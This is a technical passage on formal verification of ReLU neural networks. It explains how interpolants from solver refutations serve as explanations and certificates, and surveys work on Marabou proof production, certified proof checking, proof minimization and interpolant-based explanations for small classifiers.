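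The interpolation algorithm does not favour the exact boundary. The interpolant depends on which conflict the theory solver reports, and that can change with the order in which the solver processes the constraints. Kolárik and colleagues call the algorithms "blind" in this setting because they use no information about classification and give the user little control over the form of the result. Interpolants for ordinary programs have the same ambiguity. For the Fibonacci program cut after one round, Rümmer lists both b ≥ 1 and "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" as correct interpolants. An interpolant is therefore a reason that one proof used, and there may be others that are simpler or more general.

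This matters most when a variable is missing from the interpolant. When x1 + x3 ≥ 4, x2 cannot change the class as long as it stays within its limits. The network still depends on x2 elsewhere, which an engineer who sees only the formula might miss. At (0, 4, 0), for example, h2 is 4 and the network chooses class 2. The limits on x2 are also easy to overlook because they are in B and not in the interpolant. With x2 = 10, the input (1, 10, 3) satisfies x1 + x3 ≥ 4 but gets class 2. The formulas from the other two proofs remain correct outside the cube because those proofs never used its limits, but a reader cannot see this difference in the formulas themselves.

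An interpolant can also contain conditions that the conclusion doesn't need. Labbaf and colleagues give the example of 2x1 + x3 ≥ 7 and x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 2, with x3 = 1. The left-hand sides are the sums inside h1 and h2, apart from a change of sign in the second. For the network above, x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 2 already guarantees class 1, so the other inequality is unnecessary. Their tool can look for such conditions and delete them, but this requires further solver calls.

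The dependence on the proof is less of a problem if the user collects several interpolants. Labbaf and colleagues recommend trying more than one algorithm and choosing among the results. They also point out that users can merge space explanations with "or", because if two formulas each guarantee class 1, so does their disjunction. Merging the three Farkas interpolants in the table this way gives a larger region than any of them alone.

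The user can also influence the result by moving part of the input into B. Suppose x3 = 3 goes into B and only x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 stay in A. The shared variables are now x1 and x2, and the phase proof gives x1 − x2 ≥ 0, with the dual x1 − x2 ≥ −3. Labbaf and colleagues use this method to isolate the relationship between a chosen pair of inputs. The shorter formula's guarantee is narrower because it applies only when x3 is exactly 3.

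### Moving the cut to the hidden layer

In Bollig's translation, two consecutive parts of a network share only the variables that carry values from one to the other. A cut between the hidden layer and the output therefore leaves h1 and h2 as the only shared variables. For the region x1 + x3 ≥ 4, the two groups are

- A: x1 + x3 ≥ 4, the limits 0 and 4 on each input, and the two neurons
- B: h1 < 4h2

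In the active phase of h2, A is unsatisfiable because z2 > 0 requires x2 > x1 + x3 ≥ 4, so the partial interpolant is "false". In the inactive phase, h2 = 0 and h1 ≥ 0 together give h1 − 4h2 ≥ 0. The phase conditions now occur only in A, so the resolution step joins the two results with "or", and the interpolant is h1 ≥ 4h2.

This formula is just the output layer's rule for choosing class 1. Anyone could read it from the last layer's weights without a proof, and it gives no information about the region x1 + x3 ≥ 4 beyond its classification. The decomposed Farkas interpolant for the same refutation, h2 ≤ 0 and h1 ≥ 0, is more informative. It shows that the second neuron stays inactive throughout the region, which is why the network chooses class 1.

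A solver can also cut the problem at both places. The result is a sequence interpolant, which Rümmer defines as a series of formulas, one for each cut, in which each formula and the next part of the problem together imply the following formula. One such sequence for this region is

x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0, then h1 ≥ 4h2.

The region and the input limits imply the first inequality. That inequality makes h2 inactive, so h1 ≥ 4h2, which contradicts h1 < 4h2. The sequence is a layer-by-layer argument in which each step is a smaller problem than the original.

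The formula at the hidden layer is easier to reuse than the one at the input. Once a solver has shown that h1 ≥ 4h2 leads to class 1, a proof for any other input region only has to show that the inequality holds there, which involves just the first layer. This saves little work in a network this small, but it can save considerable work in a deep one.

### Layer properties

Researchers were stating reasons at hidden layers before anyone extracted space explanations from proofs. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, defined a layer property as a pattern of active and inactive neurons in one layer that guarantees a given output. In the example network, "h2 is inactive" is a layer property for class 1. To prove that every input in a region A gives an output in B, they look for a pattern σ and prove two statements:

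- every input in A produces the pattern σ,
- every input that produces σ gives an output in B.

Gopinath and colleagues describe these activation patterns as interpolants. The name fits because a proved pattern meets all three conditions for an interpolant when the network is cut at the pattern's layer. They get candidate patterns from data rather than from a refutation. They run the network on many inputs, record which neurons are active, and train a decision tree to predict the output from this record. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern, which a solver then tries to prove.

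Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on one of the 45 networks in an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One property is that a certain region of inputs always leads to the advice "clear of conflict". The solver Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove this directly. With a pattern at the fifth layer, it took seven minutes, two for the first statement and five for the second. For two harder properties, no single pattern covered all the known inputs in the region. The best one covered 5,276 of 7,618 in one case and 256 of 441 in the other. They had to divide these regions into many pieces and check them in parallel, which was still faster than a direct proof.

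The seven-minute proof succeeded only after the pattern was extended to 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A list of 48 active and inactive neurons can speed up a proof, but it explains very little to a person.

Such patterns also can't express relations between neurons. Both h1 and h2 are active at (2, 4, 1), which the example network assigns to class 1, and at (0, 4, 1), which it assigns to class 2. No pattern over the hidden layer can separate these inputs, but the inequality h1 ≥ 4h2 does. The 2019 paper left linear combinations of neuron values for future work, but interpolants computed from linear arithmetic routinely contain them.

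*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents the method's successor, a tool with a more general kind of rule. A rule can compare each neuron with a threshold, as in "h1 ≥ 4 and h2 ≤ 1", but it still treats each neuron separately. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the solver Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. But the rule comes close to restating the network's answer, because it consists of twelve thresholds on a layer with ten neurons, apparently one neuron for each digit. The 2019 paper had warned that properties become uninteresting when the layer is too close to the output. The proof also covers only inputs and neuron values within the ranges found in matching training images.

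A rule for the digit 2, stated at an earlier layer of 32 neurons, was harder to verify. Marabou excluded six of the nine other digits but timed out on the other three. Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but they tested those rules only on data. The rule for correct answers was right on about 67 per cent of the test images it applied to, so it is a statistical regularity and not an interpolant.

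Standard tools offer limited support for analysing hidden layers. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), users could not specify properties of hidden neurons in VNN-LIB, the usual format for queries to network verifiers, without special tooling. They can work around this by saving the network as two shorter ones, so that the hidden values become the outputs of the first and the inputs of the second. Labbaf and colleagues have a tool that computes interpolants from proofs, but they leave the analysis of hidden layers to future work.

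### What the hidden variables mean

An input-level interpolant uses variables that already mean something to the engineer. In ACAS Xu, these include the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. A formula over h1 and h2 instead uses intermediate results, which nobody chose for their meaning.

Even the numbers in such a formula are partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply all the weights into h2 by 4 and change its weights in the output scores from −4 and 4 to −1 and 1. The network gives the same scores for every input, but the interpolant h1 ≥ 4h2 becomes h1 ≥ h2. The input-level formulas in the table remain correct. The factor 4 is therefore not evidence that the second neuron matters four times as much as the first.

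One remedy is to translate the formula back into conditions on the inputs. Gopinath and colleagues prove that a layer property corresponds to a union of convex input regions, one for each combination of active and inactive earlier neurons. The same reasoning works for h1 ≥ 4h2. If h2 is inactive, the region is x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0. If h2 is active, the region is x1 − x2 + x3 < 0 together with 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0. Together, these regions give the exact class boundary from the score proof.

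In a larger network, the number of regions can double with every earlier neuron. In the ACAS Xu network, one pattern at the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the known inputs. When Gopinath and colleagues translated part of it back to the inputs, they proved 3,600 input properties, each with its own convex region. The hidden-layer pattern is much shorter than this list, but an engineer can compare an entry in the list with what they know about aircraft. To find even simpler properties, the team took individual inputs and looked for the values that were enough to guarantee a layer property. In one case, the speeds of both aircraft did not matter once the distance and the two angles were fixed. Domain experts confirmed that this property of the network was valid and new to them.

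Another remedy is to connect the neurons with concepts that people use. Prophecy can learn rules that predict a human-labelled feature of the input instead of the network's output. If such a rule linked high values of h2 to, say, the presence of a pedestrian, an engineer could read "h2 ≤ 0" as "no pedestrian". But the link is learned from labelled examples and isn't proven for other inputs, so the solver's guarantee applies only to "h2 ≤ 0".

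## What must be checked before an interpolant counts as a certificate?

The inequality x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 guarantees class 1 in the three-input network, but reading it isn't enough to confirm this. If a bug made the solver print x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ −3 instead, the result would look just as plausible, even though the input (0, 3, 0) satisfies it and gets class 2. An interpolant therefore counts as a certificate only with evidence that A implies it and that it contradicts B. The condition on shared variables is easier to check, since a program only has to compare lists of variables.

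The formula alone is especially weak evidence of safety when the cut is at the inputs. A then contains only input variables, all of which also occur in B, so A itself is an interpolant if the network is safe. For the toy controller, this gives 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. Anyone can write down the input region without running a solver, but it is an interpolant only if the network is safe, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish.

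### How the cut divides the work

Checking that A implies I is easy when the cut is at the inputs, because no neurons are involved. Suppose A is the region where x1 + x3 ≥ 4 and x2 ≤ 4, and I is x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0. Subtracting A's second inequality from its first gives I. If an interpolant consists of several inequalities joined by "and", the checker needs one such calculation for each. An "or" can take more work, because different parts of A may satisfy different alternatives.

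Checking that I contradicts B, however, involves the whole network. It is the original verification problem with I in place of the input region. With the cut at the outputs, checking that A implies I involves the whole network instead. For the toy controller, y ≤ 1 obviously contradicts y ≥ 2, but the proof that A implies y ≤ 1 must cover both phases of the neuron.

A cut at a hidden layer splits the network between the two checks. Suppose there are ten neurons before the cut and ten after it. A solver that works on the whole network may have to consider 2^20 combinations of phases (about a million). If the interpolant is a plain list of inequalities, each check involves at most 2^10 (1,024). This is why a pattern at the fifth layer made Gopinath and colleagues' ACAS Xu proof so much faster. The speedup depends on finding a simple interpolant. If the interpolant needs a separate alternative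 for every combination of phases before the cut, the solver has to consider each alternative with every combination after the cut, and the split doesn't reduce the work.

### Why short proofs cannot be expected in general

Evidence that a network is unsafe is always short, since one counterexample is enough. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence, and coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an unsafe input is NP-complete, so every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

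Safe networks are the "no" answers to this problem. If they all had short proofs, so would the "no" answers to every other problem in NP, and NP would equal coNP. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that whether NP equals coNP is a major open problem, so a method that always gives short safety proofs may be impossible.

Interpolants do not avoid this. If the cut is at the inputs, the region itself is always a short interpolant, so any unavoidable length must be in the proof that the region contradicts B. If the cut is at a hidden layer, the length can be in the interpolant or in either proof. But the result concerns ReLU networks in general, and particular networks can still have short proofs.

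### A certificate written out in full

The three-input network is one of these. In the earlier cut, A contains the input (1, 1, 3), and B contains the network and the condition h1 < 4h2. The certificate for x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 has two parts.

A implies the interpolant because adding x1 ≥ 1, −x2 ≥ −1 and x3 ≥ 3 gives x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3, which is stronger than the interpolant.

The proof that the interpolant contradicts B splits on the phase of the second neuron, whose weighted sum is z2 = −x1 + x2 − x3. This gives a tree with two leaves, and Farkas coefficients show that each leaf is infeasible.

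| Leaf | Constraints | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive: z2 ≤ 0, h2 = 0 | 4h2 − h1 > 0; h1 ≥ 0; h2 = 0 | 1; 1; −4 | 0 > 0 |
| Active: z2 > 0, h2 = z2 | z2 > 0; x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0; −x1 + x2 − x3 − z2 = 0 | 1; 1; 1 | 0 > 0 |

The multiplier −4 is allowed because h2 = 0 is an equation, which stays true when we multiply it by a negative number. We don't need to split on the first neuron because h1 ≥ 0 holds in both of its phases.

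A checker for this tree has four things to confirm:

- the two branches are the two phases of a neuron that really is in the network,
- every constraint in a leaf comes from B, the interpolant or the branch,
- no inequality has a negative multiplier,
- all the variables cancel in each sum, which leaves a contradiction.

It does not search for anything, and it does not need to know how the solver chose the split or the multipliers.

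Both contradictions have the form 0 > 0, so they depend on strict inequalities, but several proof formats allow only = and ≤. If we wrote the unsafe condition as h1 ≤ 4h2, the formula would have a solution at (0, 0, 0), where the two classes tie, and no proof could exist.

One way to avoid the problem is to prove the safe condition directly instead of refuting its negation. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines an entailment certificate for this purpose. It proves that a list of inequalities implies another inequality, c·v ≤ τ, where v is the vector of variables. It consists of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality in the list, such that the multiplied left-hand sides add up to c·v and the multiplied right-hand sides add up to at most τ. In the three-input network, h2 = 0 in the inactive leaf, so h1 − 4h2 = h1 ≥ 0. In the active leaf, h2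 = −x1 + x2 − x3, so h1 − 4h2 = h1 + 4(x1 − x2 + x3), which is at least 0 by the interpolant. Class 1 follows in both leaves without any strict inequality. The proof that A implies the interpolant is also an entailment certificate, so both checks can use the same format.

Gokavarapu proves that if a consistent list of linear inequalities implies another one, such a certificate always exists, with rational multipliers. A program can therefore check it in exact arithmetic, even if the solver found it with rounded numbers. For a contradictory list in d variables, at most d + 1 inequalities need a nonzero multiplier, so the evidence at each leaf stays fairly small. Very long proofs are long because they have many leaves.

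Some proofs need no splits because they over-approximate each neuron. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, two inputs lie between 0 and 1, two neurons compute z1 = max(x1 − 3/4, 0) and z2 = max(x2 − 3/4, 0), and the property is z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2. On this range, each neuron's graph lies on or below a straight line, so z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4. Adding these two inequalities to one quarter of x1 ≤ 1 and one quarter of x2 ≤ 1 gives the property. The certificate has four multipliers, and checking it does not require examining the four combinations of phases. The paper contains only small worked examples like this, so it does not establish how large the certificates become for trained networks.

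### Proof trees for trained networks

In 2022, Isac and colleagues modified the solver Marabou to record a proof during its search, and they produced proof trees for networks with hundreds of neurons. At the time, they knew of no other network verifier that could prove its "no solution" answers.

Marabou represents a network as linear equations, with lower and upper bounds on every variable. It runs the simplex method and splits on a neuron when the linear part alone does not settle the question. The proof tree has the same shape as this search, and each leaf contains a vector with one multiplier per equation. In one example, the multipliers combine the equations into −2x1 + 2x2 − b2 = 0, where x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≤ 1 and b2 ≥ 0. The left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0.

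Marabou can tighten variable bounds many thousands of times in one run, and storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory. Instead, Marabou keeps one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and updates them so that they always justify the current bounds directly from the original ones and those added by splits. Other bounds follow from the ReLU function rather than the equations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its weighted sum is also at most 5. The proof records each such step as a bound lemma with the rule used, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

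Isac and colleagues tested proof checking for the verifier Marabou on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou reported "no solution" for 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs contained more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves, from 16 queries. The team passed those 77 problems to the SMT solver cvc5, which refuted every one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right despite errors in some of its proofs, probably caused by rounding. Recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than the original search.

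I think the proofs still need checking despite the low failure rate, because a single bad leaf leaves part of the input region without a proof, and 16 of the 113 proofs had at least one. Even a checked proof does not cover Marabou's simplification of each query, which happens before it starts recording. The team also had to turn off several of Marabou's other techniques because the proofs could not yet express them. The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so users still had to trust its code and its rounding.

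### A checker with its own proof

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues removed much of this remaining trust in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write a checker and prove a theorem about the same code. They proved, by induction over the proof tree, that if the checker accepts the tree, the query has no solution. At a leaf, a version of Farkas' lemma rules out any solution. At a split, any solution of the parent must also be a solution of at least one child, so the parent has none if neither child does. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which removes the rounding problem.

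Desmartin and colleagues tested the Imandra checker on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLU neurons and a robot controller with 32. They used only proofs smaller than 5 MB, which left 276 for the first network and 180 for the second. The Imandra checker and Marabou's own checker both accepted all of them. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to solve a query, and its own checker took at most 0.03 seconds on average. The Imandra checker took about 25 seconds on the first benchmark and 27 on the second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen for ease of proof, and they expect better data structures to reduce it.

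The larger gap is that the team switched off proofs of ReLU bound lemmas for the test. They had implemented the rules for these lemmas in Imandra but had not yet proved them sound. They describe the lemmas as key to scaling to larger problems. The theorem also starts from the equations and bounds that Marabou received. A user still has to trust the translation of the network and the property into equations, the program that reads the proof file, and Imandra itself.

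### Smaller proofs

Proof size can also determine whether a certificate is available. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) found that many bound lemmas in Marabou's proofs were not needed for the proof, because Marabou stores lemmas during the search in case they turn out to be useful.

The method starts at a leaf and finds the bounds used in its contradiction. It keeps the lemmas that those bounds depend on, directly or indirectly, and deletes the rest. A further step removes lemmas that are used in the contradiction but are not necessary for it. Suppose a sum should equal 0 but its largest possible value is −2, and one lemma accounts for 1 of those 2 units. Without the lemma, the largest value is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed.

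The table compares the average proof before minimization with the result of both steps. Size is the number of vectors, one for each leaf or lemma.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Control-system certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
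| Maxpool and leaky ReLU | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Language (SafeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries, even with 16 GB. With the unused lemmas removed, it never ran out of memory, although it timed out on 29 queries, and the number of completed safety proofs rose from 82 to 107. Proofs for the digit network, which has seven layers of 250 neurons, contained fewer vectors than those for ACAS Xu but took far longer to check. Even after minimization, checking them took more than four minutes on average. That is acceptable for a certificate that someone checks once before deployment, but less so if the network is retrained every day.

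Another way to shorten a proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two parts: a proof that the smaller network is safe, and a proof that it over-approximates the original. An existing tool shrinks the network by merging neurons with similar output ranges and replacing their effect on the next layer with an interval. In one example, two neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. The next layer multiplies these outputs by 1, 1 and −5 respectively, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The smaller network drops all three neurons and adds that interval to the next neuron's constant. The checker only has to confirm each merge, which is simple interval arithmetic.

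The smaller description is close to an interpolant when the network is in A and the unsafe condition is in B, because the network implies it and it contradicts the unsafe condition. It isn't an interpolant, though, because it still mentions hidden neurons that do not occur in B. Elboher and colleagues had not implemented the method when they published it, so there are no measurements of how much it saves.

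### What an interpolant adds to a proof

A Marabou proof tree already certifies that a network is safe on a region without an interpolant. One reason to add an interpolant is that it makes half of the certificate reusable. In an ordinary proof tree, the bounds of the input region can enter the calculation at any leaf, so changing the region can invalidate the whole tree. In the three-input certificate, by contrast, the input (1, 1, 3) does not appear in the table with two leaves. To extend the guarantee to the region where x1 + x3 ≥ 4 and x2 ≤ 4, we only have to show that the new region implies x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0, which takes one subtraction. Similarly, if the interpolant is at a hidden layer and only the later layers are retrained, the proof that A implies I remains valid, and only the proof that I contradicts B has to be redone.

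The interpolant can also connect separate proofs. One tool could certify the first half of a network and another the second half, and the checker would only have to confirm that both proofs use the same formula. On a smaller scale, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) includes a proof rule that combines certified bounds from separate branches into a single lemma at their parent. The toy controller's bound y ≤ 1 holds in both phases, so it could be such a lemma, and later steps could use it without returning to the two phases.

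Finally, an interpolant can reveal a mistake that checking the proof would miss. Suppose an engineer means to enter the unsafe condition h1 < 4h2 but types h1 < 0. A ReLU output is never negative, so the solver correctly reports that there is no solution, and a checker correctly accepts the proof. But the proof uses only constraints from B, so the interpolant is "true", which would mean that every input is safe. An engineer who knows that the network sometimes chooses class 2 would notice the error. Similarly, a region whose constraints contradict each other, perhaps because of a units error, can produce the interpolant "false".

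### Getting the evidence for an interpolant

Marabou's own checker and the Imandra checker both take a query and a proof tree as input, not an interpolant. An engineer can still use them to check an interpolant by treating it as the input region of a new query. For the three-input network, this means adding a variable s = x1 − x2 + x3 with a lower bound of 0. If the interpolant is an "or", each alternative needs its own query. Marabou then has to solve the verification problem again, even though a solver has already done so to produce the interpolant.

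The second search is unnecessary if the original refutation is available, because it already contains the evidence for both checks. For a single lemma, A's Farkas coefficients certify that A's inequalities imply the interpolant. B's coefficients, with a coefficient of 1 for the interpolant, certify that the interpolant and B's inequalities are contradictory. At each resolution step, the rules for "and" and "or" preserve the two implications that the correctness proof depends on. A checker can therefore replay the refutation, compute the partial interpolants itself, and compare the final formula with the one the solver printed. If the solver simplified the formula afterwards, it also has to supply a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

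This replay would also work for proof trees, since a split on a neuron's phase plays the same role as a resolution step. But a single bound in Marabou's bound lemmas can depend on constraints from both A and B, so the checker would have to compute a partial interpolant for each lemma as well as for each leaf.

### What a perfect check leaves open

All these checkers start from a formula, and the formula can be wrong. One ACAS Xu property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The query expresses this as numerical intervals for five measurements and a condition on the outputs. A checker can confirm that the network satisfies the condition on those intervals, but not that the intervals correctly express "directly ahead".

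Such errors are easier to make and harder to spot in the usual file format, VNN-LIB. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the format accepts only questions of the form "is there an input such that…", so whoever writes the property has to negate it by hand. A one-line robustness property for images of handwritten digits takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The format also has no formally defined meaning, so no one can prove that a tool reads a file correctly.

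The region can be wrong in less obvious ways. Programs often rescale measurements before passing them to a network, so a region in metres may describe inputs that the network never receives. For image classifiers, nobody has an exact description of the images that will occur in use, so engineers commonly approximate them with small regions around the training images. A certificate for those regions does not cover images outside them. If the true region later turns out to be wider, an interpolant at the inputs may already cover it.

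Even with the right property and region, the encoding may describe a different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually read networks in the ONNX format, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes the conversion to it as largely manual and unverified. The ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition, so two programs can compute different results from the same file. The deployed network also rounds its numbers, while most encodings assume exact arithmetic.

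A complete safety argument must connect three statements: that the network has a certain property as a function on vectors, that the property still holds in the engineer's units once the input and output conversions are included, and that the rest of the system is safe if its learned component has that property. Marabou's proofs cover only the first. The specification language Vehicle addresses some of the rest. An engineer writes the property and the conversions in Vehicle, which generates the query for the verifier and passes the result to the proof assistant Agda for the argument about the larger system. Because the conversions are part of the specification, a reviewer can at least read them alongside the property.

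## What have trials on trained networks found?

The interpolants for the three-input network are single inequalities that a reader can check by hand. Solvers can also compute interpolants for trained classifiers with up to several hundred neurons, often within seconds, but these formulas can contain from dozens to tens of thousands of inequalities. Most of the evidence comes from one group at the University of Lugano, whose trials start from single inputs, such as one patient or one image, rather than from the regions that a safety property covers.

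### Three small classifiers

Labbaf and colleagues trained three networks and computed space explanations for their answers with a prototype built on OpenSMT:

- a heart-attack classifier with 13 medical inputs, two classes (high or low risk) and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, which they tested on 303 samples,
- an obesity classifier with 15 inputs, seven classes and hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons, which they tested on 50 samples,
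- a classifier for handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 784 pixels as inputs, ten classes and one hidden layer of 200 neurons, which they tested on 50 images.

As with the input (1, 1, 3), A contained one sample, and B contained the network and the negated class. The team compared the five variants of the Farkas interpolant and used McMillan's rules for every resolution step. In the table, "relaxed" is the average share of inputs that the formula no longer fixes at the sample's value, and "terms" is the average number of equations and inequalities in the formula.

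| Variant | Heart: relaxed | Heart: terms | Obesity: relaxed | Obesity: terms | MNIST: relaxed | MNIST: terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Farkas ("stronger") | 0% | 20.1 | 0% | 29.0 | 0% | 927.3 |
| Farkas ("strong") | 97% | 51.0 | 72% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| Flexible Farkas, factor 0.5 ("mid") | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| Dual Farkas ("weak") | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 46.1 | 100% | 209.0 |
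| Dual decomposed Farkas ("weaker") | 100% | 198.2 | 100% | 64.1 | 100% | 67,330.6 |

The choice of variant hardly affected the running time. An explanation took about 0.04 seconds for the heart-attack network, 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the obesity network and 9 to 11 seconds for the digit network.

The strongest variant is useless for this purpose because it returns the sample. When A is a single input, B contains all of A's variables, so no variables are eliminated and every input stays fixed at its original value. The three middle variants produce interpolants of almost identical length, probably because each theory lemma contributes one inequality in all of them and only the constant differs. The weakest variant can contribute a list of alternatives for each lemma, which would explain the 67,330 terms for a digit.

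### Shortening the formulas

Labbaf and colleagues combine their basic method, Generalize, with a second strategy, Reduce, which deletes conditions that the guarantee does not need. A quick version keeps only the parts of the interpolant that the solver used to contradict B. An exhaustive version keeps deleting conditions until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee. Deleting a condition from a list joined by "and" also weakens the formula, so the shorter explanation covers at least as many inputs.

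On the heart-attack network, the quick version shortened the "strong" formulas from 51.0 terms to 44.6 on average. The exhaustive version shortened them to 3.8 terms but raised the average time from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. The "weaker" formulas shrank from 198.2 terms to 25.9.

A formula with about four inequalities is short enough to read, but exhaustive reduction finished in time only on the smallest problem. The limit was two hours for all the samples of a data set together. The 303 heart-attack explanations took about 85 minutes, at 16.77 seconds each. Exhaustive reduction ran out of time on the obesity network, which has only 40 hidden neurons. On the digit network, even the quick version ran out of time for every variant except "stronger", where it removed nothing. The limit allowed 144 seconds for each of the 50 digit images, so a longer limit might still produce some results.

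The third strategy, Capture, puts only a few chosen inputs in A and the rest of the sample in B, as in the earlier example with x3 = 3. This makes reduction easier. For chosen pairs of inputs in the heart-attack network, exhaustive reduction averaged 9.4 terms in 2.52 seconds. Computing an interpolant over all 13 inputs and then restricting it to the pair gave 17.4 terms in 7.94 seconds. The Capture formula also covered more of the two-dimensional slice in 65 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pair, and never covered less. On the digit network, the quick version of Reduce finished in 47 seconds with Capture, but removed only about a tenth of the 939 terms.

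In one of these slices, the network predicts high risk for older patients with lower blood pressure. The solver has proved that the network behaves this way when the patient's other measurements are fixed, and the proof would hold even if the relation were medically wrong. Likewise, if the network wrongly gives a patient a low risk, the interpolant certifies that a whole region of patients gets the same answer.

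### One solver call or one per input

Most earlier methods with formal guarantees treat the inputs separately. An abductive explanation lists inputs whose current values guarantee the class, whatever values the other inputs take. At (1, 1, 3), any two of the three inputs are enough, so the explanation depends on which input the tool tries to free first. An interval explanation then widens the fixed values into ranges. For example, a tool can widen x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 to x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2, but no further. This box covers 37.5 per cent of the input cube, whereas the interpolant x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers 50 per cent. Neither region contains the other, since (1, 4, 2) is only in the box and (4, 0, 0) satisfies only the interpolant.

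Labbaf and colleagues found the same pattern on the heart-attack network. The table compares the averages, with the "weak" variant as the interpolant.

| Explanation | Relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The interpolants were the fastest to compute and freed the most inputs, but they were more than five times as long. Neither kind of explanation covered a region that contained the other's. The team used its own program to produce the interval results because the existing one handled decision trees, not networks. The team's program limited the number of attempts to widen each range, so a better one might find larger boxes.

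The number of solver calls matters more for images. VeriX, a tool for abductive explanations, calls a network verifier once per pixel, so a 50 × 50 image takes 2,500 calls, while interpolation takes one. Labbaf and colleagues compared the two on MNIST images resized to between 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. VeriX's running time rose steeply with the number of pixels, while the time to compute an interpolant stayed fairly stable.

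As the team increased the network's depth from one to four hidden layers of 50 neurons, VeriX slowed down moderately and interpolation slowed down much more. They attribute the larger slowdown to OpenSMT, a general-purpose solver with no special treatment of neural networks.

### Using the sample's own phases

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) try to fix the problem with depth. The ordinary encoding gives the solver two cases for every neuron without indicating which to try first. Running the network on the sample shows which phase each neuron is in, and the team uses this information in three ways.

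The mildest option is to use the sample to guide the solver. Whenever the solver has to guess, it picks the first undecided neuron in layer order and tries the phase that neuron has on the sample. If that guess leads to a conflict, the solver drops it as it would any other. The suggestions change only the order of the search, so they cannot make the solver accept a wrong explanation.

A more drastic method is to fix the phases. The encoding then contains only one case for each neuron and describes a simpler network, which may disagree with the real one elsewhere. To compensate, the team adds the phase conditions to the explanation. The argument for soundness is short:

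1. Wherever the phase conditions hold, the simpler network and the real one compute the same outputs.
2. Wherever the interpolant holds, the simpler network chooses the given class.
3. So wherever both hold, the real network chooses that class.

The sample satisfies both, so the guarantee is never empty.

In the three-input network, fixing the phases to those of the input (1, 1, 3) gives h1 = 2x1 + x3 and h2 = 0. Class 2 would then require 2x1 + x3 < 0, which the input limits rule out. The solver can prove this from B alone, so the interpolant can be "true". The explanation then consists of the phase conditions 2x1 + x3 > 0 and x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0. The second condition is the phase proof's dual interpolant, so the explanation covers 83 per cent of the cube, compared with 32 per cent for the Farkas interpolant. But it cannot cover inputs of the same class with other phases, such as (2, 4, 1).

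The hybrid method fixes the phase of only some neurons. It first looks for an adversarial example, an input close to the sample that the network puts in a different class. Neurons that change phase between the two inputs are probably relevant to the boundary between the classes, so the encoding keeps both of their cases, and the solver still receives suggestions for them. The encoding fixes all the other neurons.

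### Results on deeper networks

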